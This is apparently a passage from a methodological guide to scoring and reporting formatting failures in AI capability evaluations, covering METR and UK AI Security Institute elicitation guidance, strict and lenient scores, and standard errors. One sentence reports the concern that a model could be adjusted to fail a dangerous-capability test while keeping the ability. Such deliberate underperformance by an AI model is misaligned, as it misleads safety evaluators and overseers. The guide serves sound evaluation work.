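METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation in its *Resources* collection. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or light training to bring out what a model can do. The evaluator first works on practice tasks, then runs the model on separate test tasks. The guidelines sort the remaining failures by how easy they are to fix.

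| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, with a fix that works for almost any task | Not following simple formatting | Repairs it, even during the final test |
| Real: no obvious fix | Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept | Tries to reduce it on the practice tasks, then counts what remains |
| Trade-off: easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Chooses between the two treatments above |

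An evaluator can deal with a spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, correcting the mistake and letting the model continue, or counting the run as a success.

The guidelines give three signs that a model's bad habit is spurious: an attentive person without special expertise can detect and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 can learn to recognise it with high accuracy, and it happens repeatedly, mostly in the same direction. Qwen3.5-4B's habit of leaving out the "ANSWER:" line fits all three well, since anyone can see that the line is missing.

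Misclassification is the main danger. METR warns that the result will be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and may be too low if they misclassify failures in other ways or miss limitations that would be easy to fix. In the guidelines, METR presents the categories as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

Counting a run with a formatting failure as a success is the riskiest repair, because the formatting failure can hide other failures. In DeepSeek's kangaroo app, the misplaced file looked like a spurious failure that one small correction would fix. Potanin corrected it and found that the login accepted any password, all users shared one history, and saving a count twice on the same day produced two entries.

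The defence is that evaluators can rerun the task after the repair and check the result. The guidelines also suggest that a third party read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, to confirm that the remaining failures belong in the score. This takes time that evaluators may not have. After ten days with OpenAI's o1, the organisation could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities, partly because many failures still looked fixable.

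Newer guidance still includes repairing failures but focuses more on how evaluators do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that includes detecting and fixing "egregious failures". It also calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study and a record of attempts that didn't help.

In October 2025, for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined transcripts of 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks. They offered two definitions of an "issue" in a transcript, either anything that affects what the results show about capability or a spurious failure that would disappear with slightly more elicitation.

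Refusals were a much larger problem there than formatting. Errors in reading the models' tool calls were negligible, but one model never engaged with the task in about 30% of its attempts, so we can't tell from its low score whether it was able to solve those tasks. A team that checked only for malformed output would have missed these refusals.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) separates faults in the environment, such as missing tools or unclear instructions, from faults of the AI system, such as syntax errors in a tool call. For capability tests, it recommends dealing with environment faults first, because they can distort the measurement.

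This helps with only some formatting failures. If a program rejects a valid matrix given in the required sentence, the environment is clearly at fault. In Example B, the model left out the sentence and the program could not read the box, so both the model and the program need correcting.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains the most recent official advice. The network, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, advises evaluators to adapt prompts and formatting to the model when they want to know what it can do. A prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of its ability. The scoring rules, however, should stay the same for all models.

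The guidance divides the questions into three separate sets so that evaluators don't tune a prompt until it happens to work on the test questions. The evaluator explores two to five questions by hand, tunes the prompt on 70 to 80% of the total, and uses the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. The guidance calls skipping this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

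It also recommends reading transcripts of failed runs for formatting errors and comparing early results with published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the model is running in a degraded state, for instance because it has been compressed or because the chat template, which arranges messages in the form the model expects, is misconfigured. Such faults might also explain the stray marker in DeepSeek's reply, though Potanin did not test this.

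### Which mistake is more costly

Suppose a model finds the right answer to 40 of 100 questions but breaks the required format in 15 of those 40 replies. It scores 25% if formatting failures count as wrong answers and 40% if they don't. If the questions test whether the model can help someone build a weapon, and the evaluators have agreed to raise an alarm at 30%, the 25% score would not trigger the alarm, even though a malicious user could still read the right answers in the badly formatted replies.

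This is why safety evaluators worry most about underestimating a model. The UK AI Security Institute calls avoiding underestimates a key priority in areas such as cyber attacks and criminal misuse. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. METR's guidelines give another reason for active elicitation: a developer could have adjusted a model to fail a particular test while keeping most of the dangerous ability. Repairing simple failures makes this less likely to succeed.

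A company that wants to process invoices automatically has the opposite problem. If its software rejects every badly formatted reply, it will get 25 usable answers from the same 100 questions. Relying on the 40% score would lead it to buy a model that does much less than promised. If the company adds a program that repairs some of the replies, the relevant figure is between 25% and 40%, and it should test the model together with that program.

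The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes the same distinction. It advises that evaluators testing typical or reliable performance should still look for suitable settings, but that the result must reflect how the model would perform in practice. A score obtained with a carefully tuned prompt is of little use to a buyer whose customers will write their own prompts.

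Overestimating a model's capability is a problem in safety testing too, because a false alarm can delay a harmless model or waste effort on unnecessary safeguards. But underestimating it is usually worse there, so generous formatting repairs are easier to justify than in a buyer's test.

### Diagnosing a single failure

Evaluators can often identify the kind of failure by running a few more tests. Examples A and B are useful cases. For a third, suppose a user asks for a sentence about a harbour in which the letter "r" appears exactly four times. The model replies "The harbour is quiet before dawn", which contains only three.

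**Scoring the same reply more leniently** is the easiest test to run, because it needs no new output from the model. A rule that accepts `\boxed{71}` recovers the right answer in Example B, and Example A passes under loose scoring. The harbour sentence still has three r's under any rule. If a lenient rule finds a right answer, someone should check that it didn't match by accident.

Adding a direct instruction to the prompt often overcomes layout habits, as it did for nearly all the models that Freeburg told to avoid markdown. Examples seem less reliable. Many models ignored the ones in the leaderboard's prompts, so an explicit instruction would be better to try in Example B. A reminder to use four r's would probably help little, because the model already has the rule but can't count the letters reliably. Giving it room to reason helps more, as o4-mini's results in Skripko's test suggest.

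A useful variation is for the evaluator to return the reply with a message saying which part of the format is wrong and let the model retry. If the model corrects the format and leaves the answer unchanged, the original content was probably sound.

One way to check whether a failure is spurious is to try the same fix on other tasks. According to the 2024 guidelines, a fix for a spurious failure should work almost everywhere. Accepting boxed answers works for algebra as well as geometry. For Example A, an instruction to begin directly with the description should work for other kinds of writing too. Deleting the first line of every reply would not work, because many replies have no introduction.

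The letter count is more complicated. A program could count letters in any sentence, so access to code might fix this failure everywhere. Under the guidelines, an error in mental arithmetic is similarly a trade-off if the model could have used code and a real failure if it had no alternative. Miscounting letters without a tool therefore seems to be a real failure too. An attentive person can easily spot the mistake, but the errors probably go in both directions, with too many r's in one sentence and too few in the next.

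One test is to reword the prompt. A failure that appears in only one wording may come from an ambiguous instruction or from chance. Even GPT-5 sometimes failed a reworded version of an IFEval prompt it had passed, so one failed reply is weak evidence. A failure that appears in every wording is harder to interpret, because it could come from a lack of ability or from a habit as strong as the DeepSeek models' use of boxes.

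Comparing weaker and stronger models can help show whether a failure reflects a lack of ability. If the failure disappears in stronger models, it probably depends on ability, either to meet the constraint itself or to handle the format and the task together. The gap between low-cost and frontier models in Huang and colleagues' test suggests that failures on structured files are of this kind. Errors in letter counts may be too, since GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had no trouble with counting in CAPITU. If strong models fail as often as weak ones, or more often, the cause may instead be the scoring program or a habit from training, as with DeepSeek's boxed answers.

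The table gives the likely results for the three cases. Only the first row is certain, because the examples are illustrations and nobody has run the other tests on them.

| Test | Example A: opening line | Example B: boxed answer | Miscounted letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does lenient scoring recover it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does a reminder or example fix it? | A reminder probably would | A reminder might, examples often didn't | Probably not |
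| Does one fix work across tasks? | Probably | Yes, for mathematics | Only a tool or room to reason |
| Does it return under rewording? | Sometimes | Probably | Probably |
| Does it persist in stronger models? | Sometimes | In some of them | Less often with reasoning |

The tests support Hugging Face's later view of Example B. The zero is a scoring artefact if the score is meant to measure mathematical ability, but it would be fair in a test of whether models can copy a layout.

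Example A comes from a test of instruction following, so the strict failure counts. The user wanted everything in lowercase and without commas, and the opening line was part of the reply. The model failed to leave out an introduction, but it wrote the next 60 words in lowercase, so the failure is poor evidence that it can't write in lowercase.

The miscounted letter is a failure of capability under the conditions of the test, which allowed no tools and no room to reason. If the same model succeeds when it can run code, that result is useful, but it measures the model and the tool together.

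## How to score and report formatting failures

No single accuracy figure suits every purpose when a test produces replies like Example B. Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion by recording whether the extraction rule found an answer in each reply and, separately, whether the answer was right.

### Three scores from the same replies

Let c be the share of replies that the extraction rule can read, a the accuracy among those replies, and u the accuracy among the unreadable ones. There are three common ways to turn these into a score:

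- Unreadable replies count as wrong: strict score = c × a
- Right answers count in any format: lenient score = c × a + (1 − c) × u
- Unreadable replies are left out: score = a

These scores are for tests with right answers. The table shows them for two invented models that each answered the same 200 questions. IFEval's strict and loose scores, by contrast, measure only whether a response follows its constraints.

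| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and right | 112 | 137 |
| Readable and wrong | 28 | 59 |
| Unreadable but right | 45 | 2 |
| Unreadable and wrong | 15 | 2 |
| Strict score | 56.0% | 68.5% |
| Lenient score | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| Score without unreadable replies | 80.0% | 69.9% |

Model B leads by 12.5 points under strict scoring and trails by 9 under lenient scoring. The strict lead has two parts:

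difference in strict score = (difference in c × average a) + (difference in a × average c)

B's better formatting adds 21.0 points (0.28 × 0.749) to its score, while its lower accuracy on readable replies subtracts 8.5 points (0.101 × 0.84). B is therefore ahead only because of its formatting.

The strict score estimates how often a program that needs this format will receive a correct answer, while the lenient score estimates how often the reply contains one in any format. Leaving out unreadable replies gives the accuracy only on questions where the model followed the format, which people rarely want to know.

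Changing the scoring method can substantially reorder real model rankings. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, once by matching text and once with a model grader. Only one model had the same rank under both methods, and the rank correlation was −0.27, not significantly different from zero. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under text matching, but the grader accepted 93.9% of the answers that text matching had rejected.

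Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, because the grader's scores all fell between 87.2% and 94.8%, and each has a margin of error of about three points. The models also had different token limits. Pall recommends strict scoring to anyone whose software depends on the format, but doesn't conclude that one method is right.

A program can sometimes extract a value from a reply that breaks the required format, so *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) records readability and format compliance separately. If the extraction rule accepts such replies, c is higher than the compliance rate, and both belong in the results.

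### What to do with unreadable replies

Leaving out unreadable replies changes a score by (1 − c) × (a − u) compared with lenient scoring, where c is the share of replies that are readable, a is the accuracy of those replies, and u is the accuracy of the unreadable ones. The change is only 1.5 points for Model A, because its unreadable replies were nearly as accurate as the others. It is larger when hard questions cause the formatting failures.

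Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and unreadable replies are left out of the score. One model gets 90 of the easy questions right but runs out of tokens on every hard one, so it scores 90%. Another model gets the same 90 easy questions right, finishes the hard ones and gets 40 of them right. It scores 65%, although it solved 40 more problems. OLMo 3 32B's many parse failures on GPQA suggest that this can happen in practice.

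A fairer variant keeps only the questions for which every reply in a comparison was readable. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification test, first counted unreadable replies as errors, then used this variant as a check. Out of 38,377 documents, one model gave unreadable replies to 9 and another to 2,771. The check changed some differences between prompts by about half a point but reversed none. The model or prompt with the most failures still largely determines which questions remain.

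Failure rates can also differ between the conditions of an experiment. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation influence a model's next yes-or-no judgement. Without earlier verdicts, 9.7% of replies were unreadable, compared with 6.3% after a series of "no" verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 caused most of the difference by giving long conditional answers, and the main conclusions held without its replies.

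If nobody has checked the unreadable replies, u is unknown, but the lenient score must lie between c × a and c × a + (1 − c). The range is 56% to 86% for Model A and 68.5% to 70.5% for Model B, so the ranking depends on A's 60 unreadable replies. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) takes a similar approach to verdicts on harmful replies, reporting results with unreadable verdicts left out, counted as safe, and counted as harmful. Changing the grader's prompt had an average effect of 11.5 points under the first two treatments and 13.7 under the third.

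Evaluators should decide in advance how many failures they will tolerate. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) set a threshold of 5% and planned to calculate worst-case bounds if failures mattered. Only 15 of its 61,459 replies were unreadable, so it didn't need the bounds.

Replies can be unreadable for reasons other than formatting. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), 8.2% of replies had no readable answer, mostly because the output was empty or the request to the model had failed. An evaluator should repeat failed requests, and count refusals and replies that hit the token limit separately.

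Retrying may not recover the remaining unreadable replies. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, sent the prompt again to three models that had given unreadable replies, and none of the replies could be recovered. It includes these replies in the total but doesn't count them as errors of any kind. This lowers every error rate, so it's important to report the number of unreadable replies too.

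### Published designs with two measurements

In *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured correctness and compliance separately on 334 university-level science problems. One audit compares the answer with the reference and ignores broken constraints. The other checks each constraint and passes the reply only if it satisfies all of them. The constraints are scientific, such as stating assumptions or checking units, so the results are not rates of formatting failure, but the design would also work for formats.

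Strong models got more than 80% of the answers right, but none satisfied every constraint in more than 29.6% of the problems with several constraints. A single strict score would have been low without showing that the science was mostly right. The separate scores also helped Su and colleagues follow the effects of training on Qwen3-8B:

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3% | 2.1% |
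| After training on worked solutions | 30.2% | 3.1% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 7.0% |

The worked solutions mainly improved correctness, while reinforcement learning more than doubled compliance and changed correctness by only about five problems.

Both measurements in this design need a reliable grader. Su and colleagues used simple rules where possible and otherwise required two model graders to agree. At first, the pass rates the two graders assigned differed by 19.3 points. More explicit grading instructions reduced the gap to 2.3 points.

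Separate rates also don't show how often a reply is both right and compliant. If a model is right 80% of the time and compliant 30% of the time, anywhere from 10% to 30% of its replies could be both. A company that needs replies to be both would have to know the exact figure.

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, compares direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in three small models, without using a grader. On multiple-choice tests, the strict score counts a reply without a single valid option letter as wrong, and the compliance rate is the share of replies with such a letter. Dividing the strict score by the compliance rate gives the accuracy among readable replies.

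This could help explain one of the paper's more surprising results, that Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 81% to 52% when it reasoned step by step. The format would have been the problem if, for example, only 60% of those replies had contained a valid letter, because accuracy among them would have been 87%. If nearly all had contained one, the reasoning would have made the answers worse.

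Vera says the paper reports compliance alongside accuracy, but its main results table gives only accuracy and two measures of the model's internal state. The cause of the fall in accuracy is therefore unclear, and the 512-token limit on the longer replies may have contributed. Even with the compliance rate, this design couldn't show how many unreadable replies were correct.

Reporting four counts for each model, as in the table for Models A and B, avoids both gaps. Readers can use the counts to calculate c, a, u and all three scores.

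### Standard errors when constraints share a prompt

A score from 200 questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. The standard error measures the uncertainty in that estimate. For a share p of n independent results, it is approximately √(p × (1 − p) / n), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. Model A's lenient score of 78.5% has a standard error of 2.9 points.

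The formula assumes independent results, so it doesn't suit constraints that share a prompt, as in Example A. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such groups:

clustered error = √(ordinary error² + S / n²)

To find S, subtract the overall average from each result. For every pair of results from the same prompt, multiply the two differences together. Then add up the products and double the sum.

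Suppose models satisfy 80% of constraints on average. Example A has one pass and two failures under strict scoring, so its differences from the average are 0.2, −0.8 and −0.8. Multiplying the two failures' differences gives 0.64, and multiplying the pass's difference by each failure's gives −0.16 twice. These products sum to 0.32. S counts each pair twice, so the prompt adds 0.64 to S and increases the standard error. If results within prompts are unrelated, the contributions from different prompts roughly cancel out.

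The correction can be large. With 100 prompts of three constraints each and an average of 80%, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points for instruction-level accuracy. If the constraints in a prompt always pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4.0 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. For IFEval, the factor can't be greater than about 1.7, because each prompt has at most three constraints.

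Prompt-level accuracy has only one result per prompt, so Inspect Evals uses the ordinary standard error formula for it. But prompts can also form groups, such as the ten versions of one prompt in the reliable@10 test or repeated attempts at the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions rather than single versions. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

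When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference in score for each question and then the standard error of those differences. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so this removes some of the noise. If the results of Models A and B were independent, A's 9-point lead under lenient scoring would have a 95% interval of 0.4 to 17.6 points. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 2.9 to 15.1 points.

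The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do both the paired and the clustered calculations. The US standards agency NIST has proposed statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty more precisely.

### Whether all violations should weigh the same

Instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy both give a stray comma the same weight as a missing field that stops a program. This makes the scores easy to compare, but they may not reflect how much trouble the failures cause.

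Suppose two models each write 100 replies. The first adds an unwanted introduction to ten of them, and the second leaves out a required field in four. With equal weights, the second model looks better. If a missing field counts five times as much as an introduction, the first model looks better, with 10 penalty points against 20. If the software removes introductions automatically, the first model's failures have no effect.

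*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a test of editing office documents, weights the checks in its easiest set to total 100 points: 10 for a readable file, 10 for its structure, 70 for the requested edit and 10 for leaving everything else unchanged. The main score is still the share of files that pass every required check, and the weighted score helps explain the failures.

Fixed weights don't work well when one failure makes other checks impossible. If a presentation's structure is so damaged that the program can't match its objects to the originals, the presentation also fails the checks on the edit and on the unchanged parts. A purely structural fault can therefore lower the score by far more than 10 points. The paper treats the correctness of the content in such files as unknown, which is more accurate than calling the content wrong.

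Su and colleagues avoid exact weights by dividing the evidence required for each constraint into main and secondary points. Their loose mode does not penalize missing secondary points. This division is easier to justify than saying that one violation is exactly five times as bad as another, though someone still has to decide which points are secondary.

The people who will use a model are in the best position to make these decisions because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues, they know which failures matter and how many they can tolerate. A public benchmark has many kinds of users, so its developers should publish unweighted pass rates for each type of constraint and let users apply their own weights. If the developers also publish a weighted score, they should choose the weights before seeing the results, since a later choice could favour a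 particular model.

### A procedure for each purpose

The purpose of the evaluation determines which score should come first and how much help the model may receive. These are recommendations based on the evidence above, not an established standard.

| Purpose | Leading score | Permitted help |
|---|---|---|
| Product use | Strict | Whatever the product will provide |
| Subject knowledge | Lenient, beside the compliance rate | Reminders and format-only retries for every model |
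| Dangerous ability | Lenient, with its upper bound | Any reminder, retry, tool or repair |
| Before and after training | Strict and lenient | The same for both versions |

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) counts an answer only if it is right and in a valid format, because the software receiving the answers can't use a malformed one. A test for product use should include the product's own retries, repairs and constrained decoding. It should also report the first-attempt score, since retries take time and money.

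Constrained decoding can be worthwhile here even if it slightly lowers accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcing JSON raised the share of valid replies from 65.0% to 96.2%, while lenient accuracy fell from 56.4% to 54.3%. If validity and correctness were unrelated, the share of replies that were both valid and correct would have risen from about 37% to about 52%.

When a test measures subject knowledge, a retry message should mention only the format. If the model changes its answer on the retry, the evaluator should score the original answer, because otherwise bad formatting would give the model a second attempt at the question. Constrained decoding is best limited to the final answer.

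When evaluators test for a dangerous ability, the upper bound c × a + (1 − c) can show whether they need to read the unreadable replies by hand. The bound is the strict score plus the share of unreadable replies. If the evaluators raise an alarm at 30%, a model with a strict score of 20% and 5% unreadable replies can't reach the threshold through better extraction, because its upper bound is 25%. With 15% unreadable replies the bound is 35%, so someone has to read them. The bound applies only to the replies already collected, and better prompts or fewer refusals could still raise the score.

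A strict score alone can greatly exaggerate what a model has learned from training. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0% before training and 83.5% after under the original scoring, which usually required an "ANSWER:" line. With a model grader, its score rose from 85.0% to 92.0%, so most of the apparent gain came from learning the format.

Lenient grading can distort comparisons between the untrained and trained versions of a model. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) compared ways of giving database information to models that write queries. Answers depended least on lenient grading when the model had received an explicit answer format. This suggests that a lenient grader's errors may affect the untrained version more, so the evaluator should check a sample of verdicts for both versions.

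Whatever the purpose of the evaluation, the evaluator should fix the prompt, token limit, extraction rule and number of retries before the final run. The extraction rule should also be the same for every model, even if the prompts differ. If it changes later, the evaluator has to rescore every stored reply. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* rescored its stored replies after extending its program to read ratios and grouped digits, and none of the 804 results changed.

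The same scoring rule can affect models differently. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a more lenient rule for mathematical answers raised Gemini's accuracy by 6.7 points and GPT-4.1's by 2.9, because Gemini more often wrote fractions and degrees in unusual forms. Publishing the scores under both rules shows this difference.

Someone should then read a sample of the replies. Dubois and colleagues recommend random or targeted sampling, with extra examples of rare but important cases. A targeted sample helps find causes, and the diagnostic tests for single failures can help sort them. Estimating u, however, requires a random sample of the unreadable replies.

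The sample can be fairly small. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 replies are unreadable, and a reader finds that 75 out of a random 100 of them contain the right answer. The standard error of u is 4.3 points, but u applies to only 30% of the replies, so this adds 1.3 points of uncertainty to the lenient score. The reader should also check some readable replies that the program marked wrong, to catch errors in matching.

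The published results should include:

- the four counts for each model, with standard errors and the number of prompts
- the number of refusals, failed requests and replies cut off by the token limit
- the prompts, the scoring code, and any retries or repairs
- the model version, the provider and the settings
- the size of the sample read by hand and what the readers found

The replies themselves are even more useful than these figures, because other researchers can apply a different extraction rule to logged replies without paying to run the models again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any model grader. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that developers should normally release them, with restricted access where necessary.
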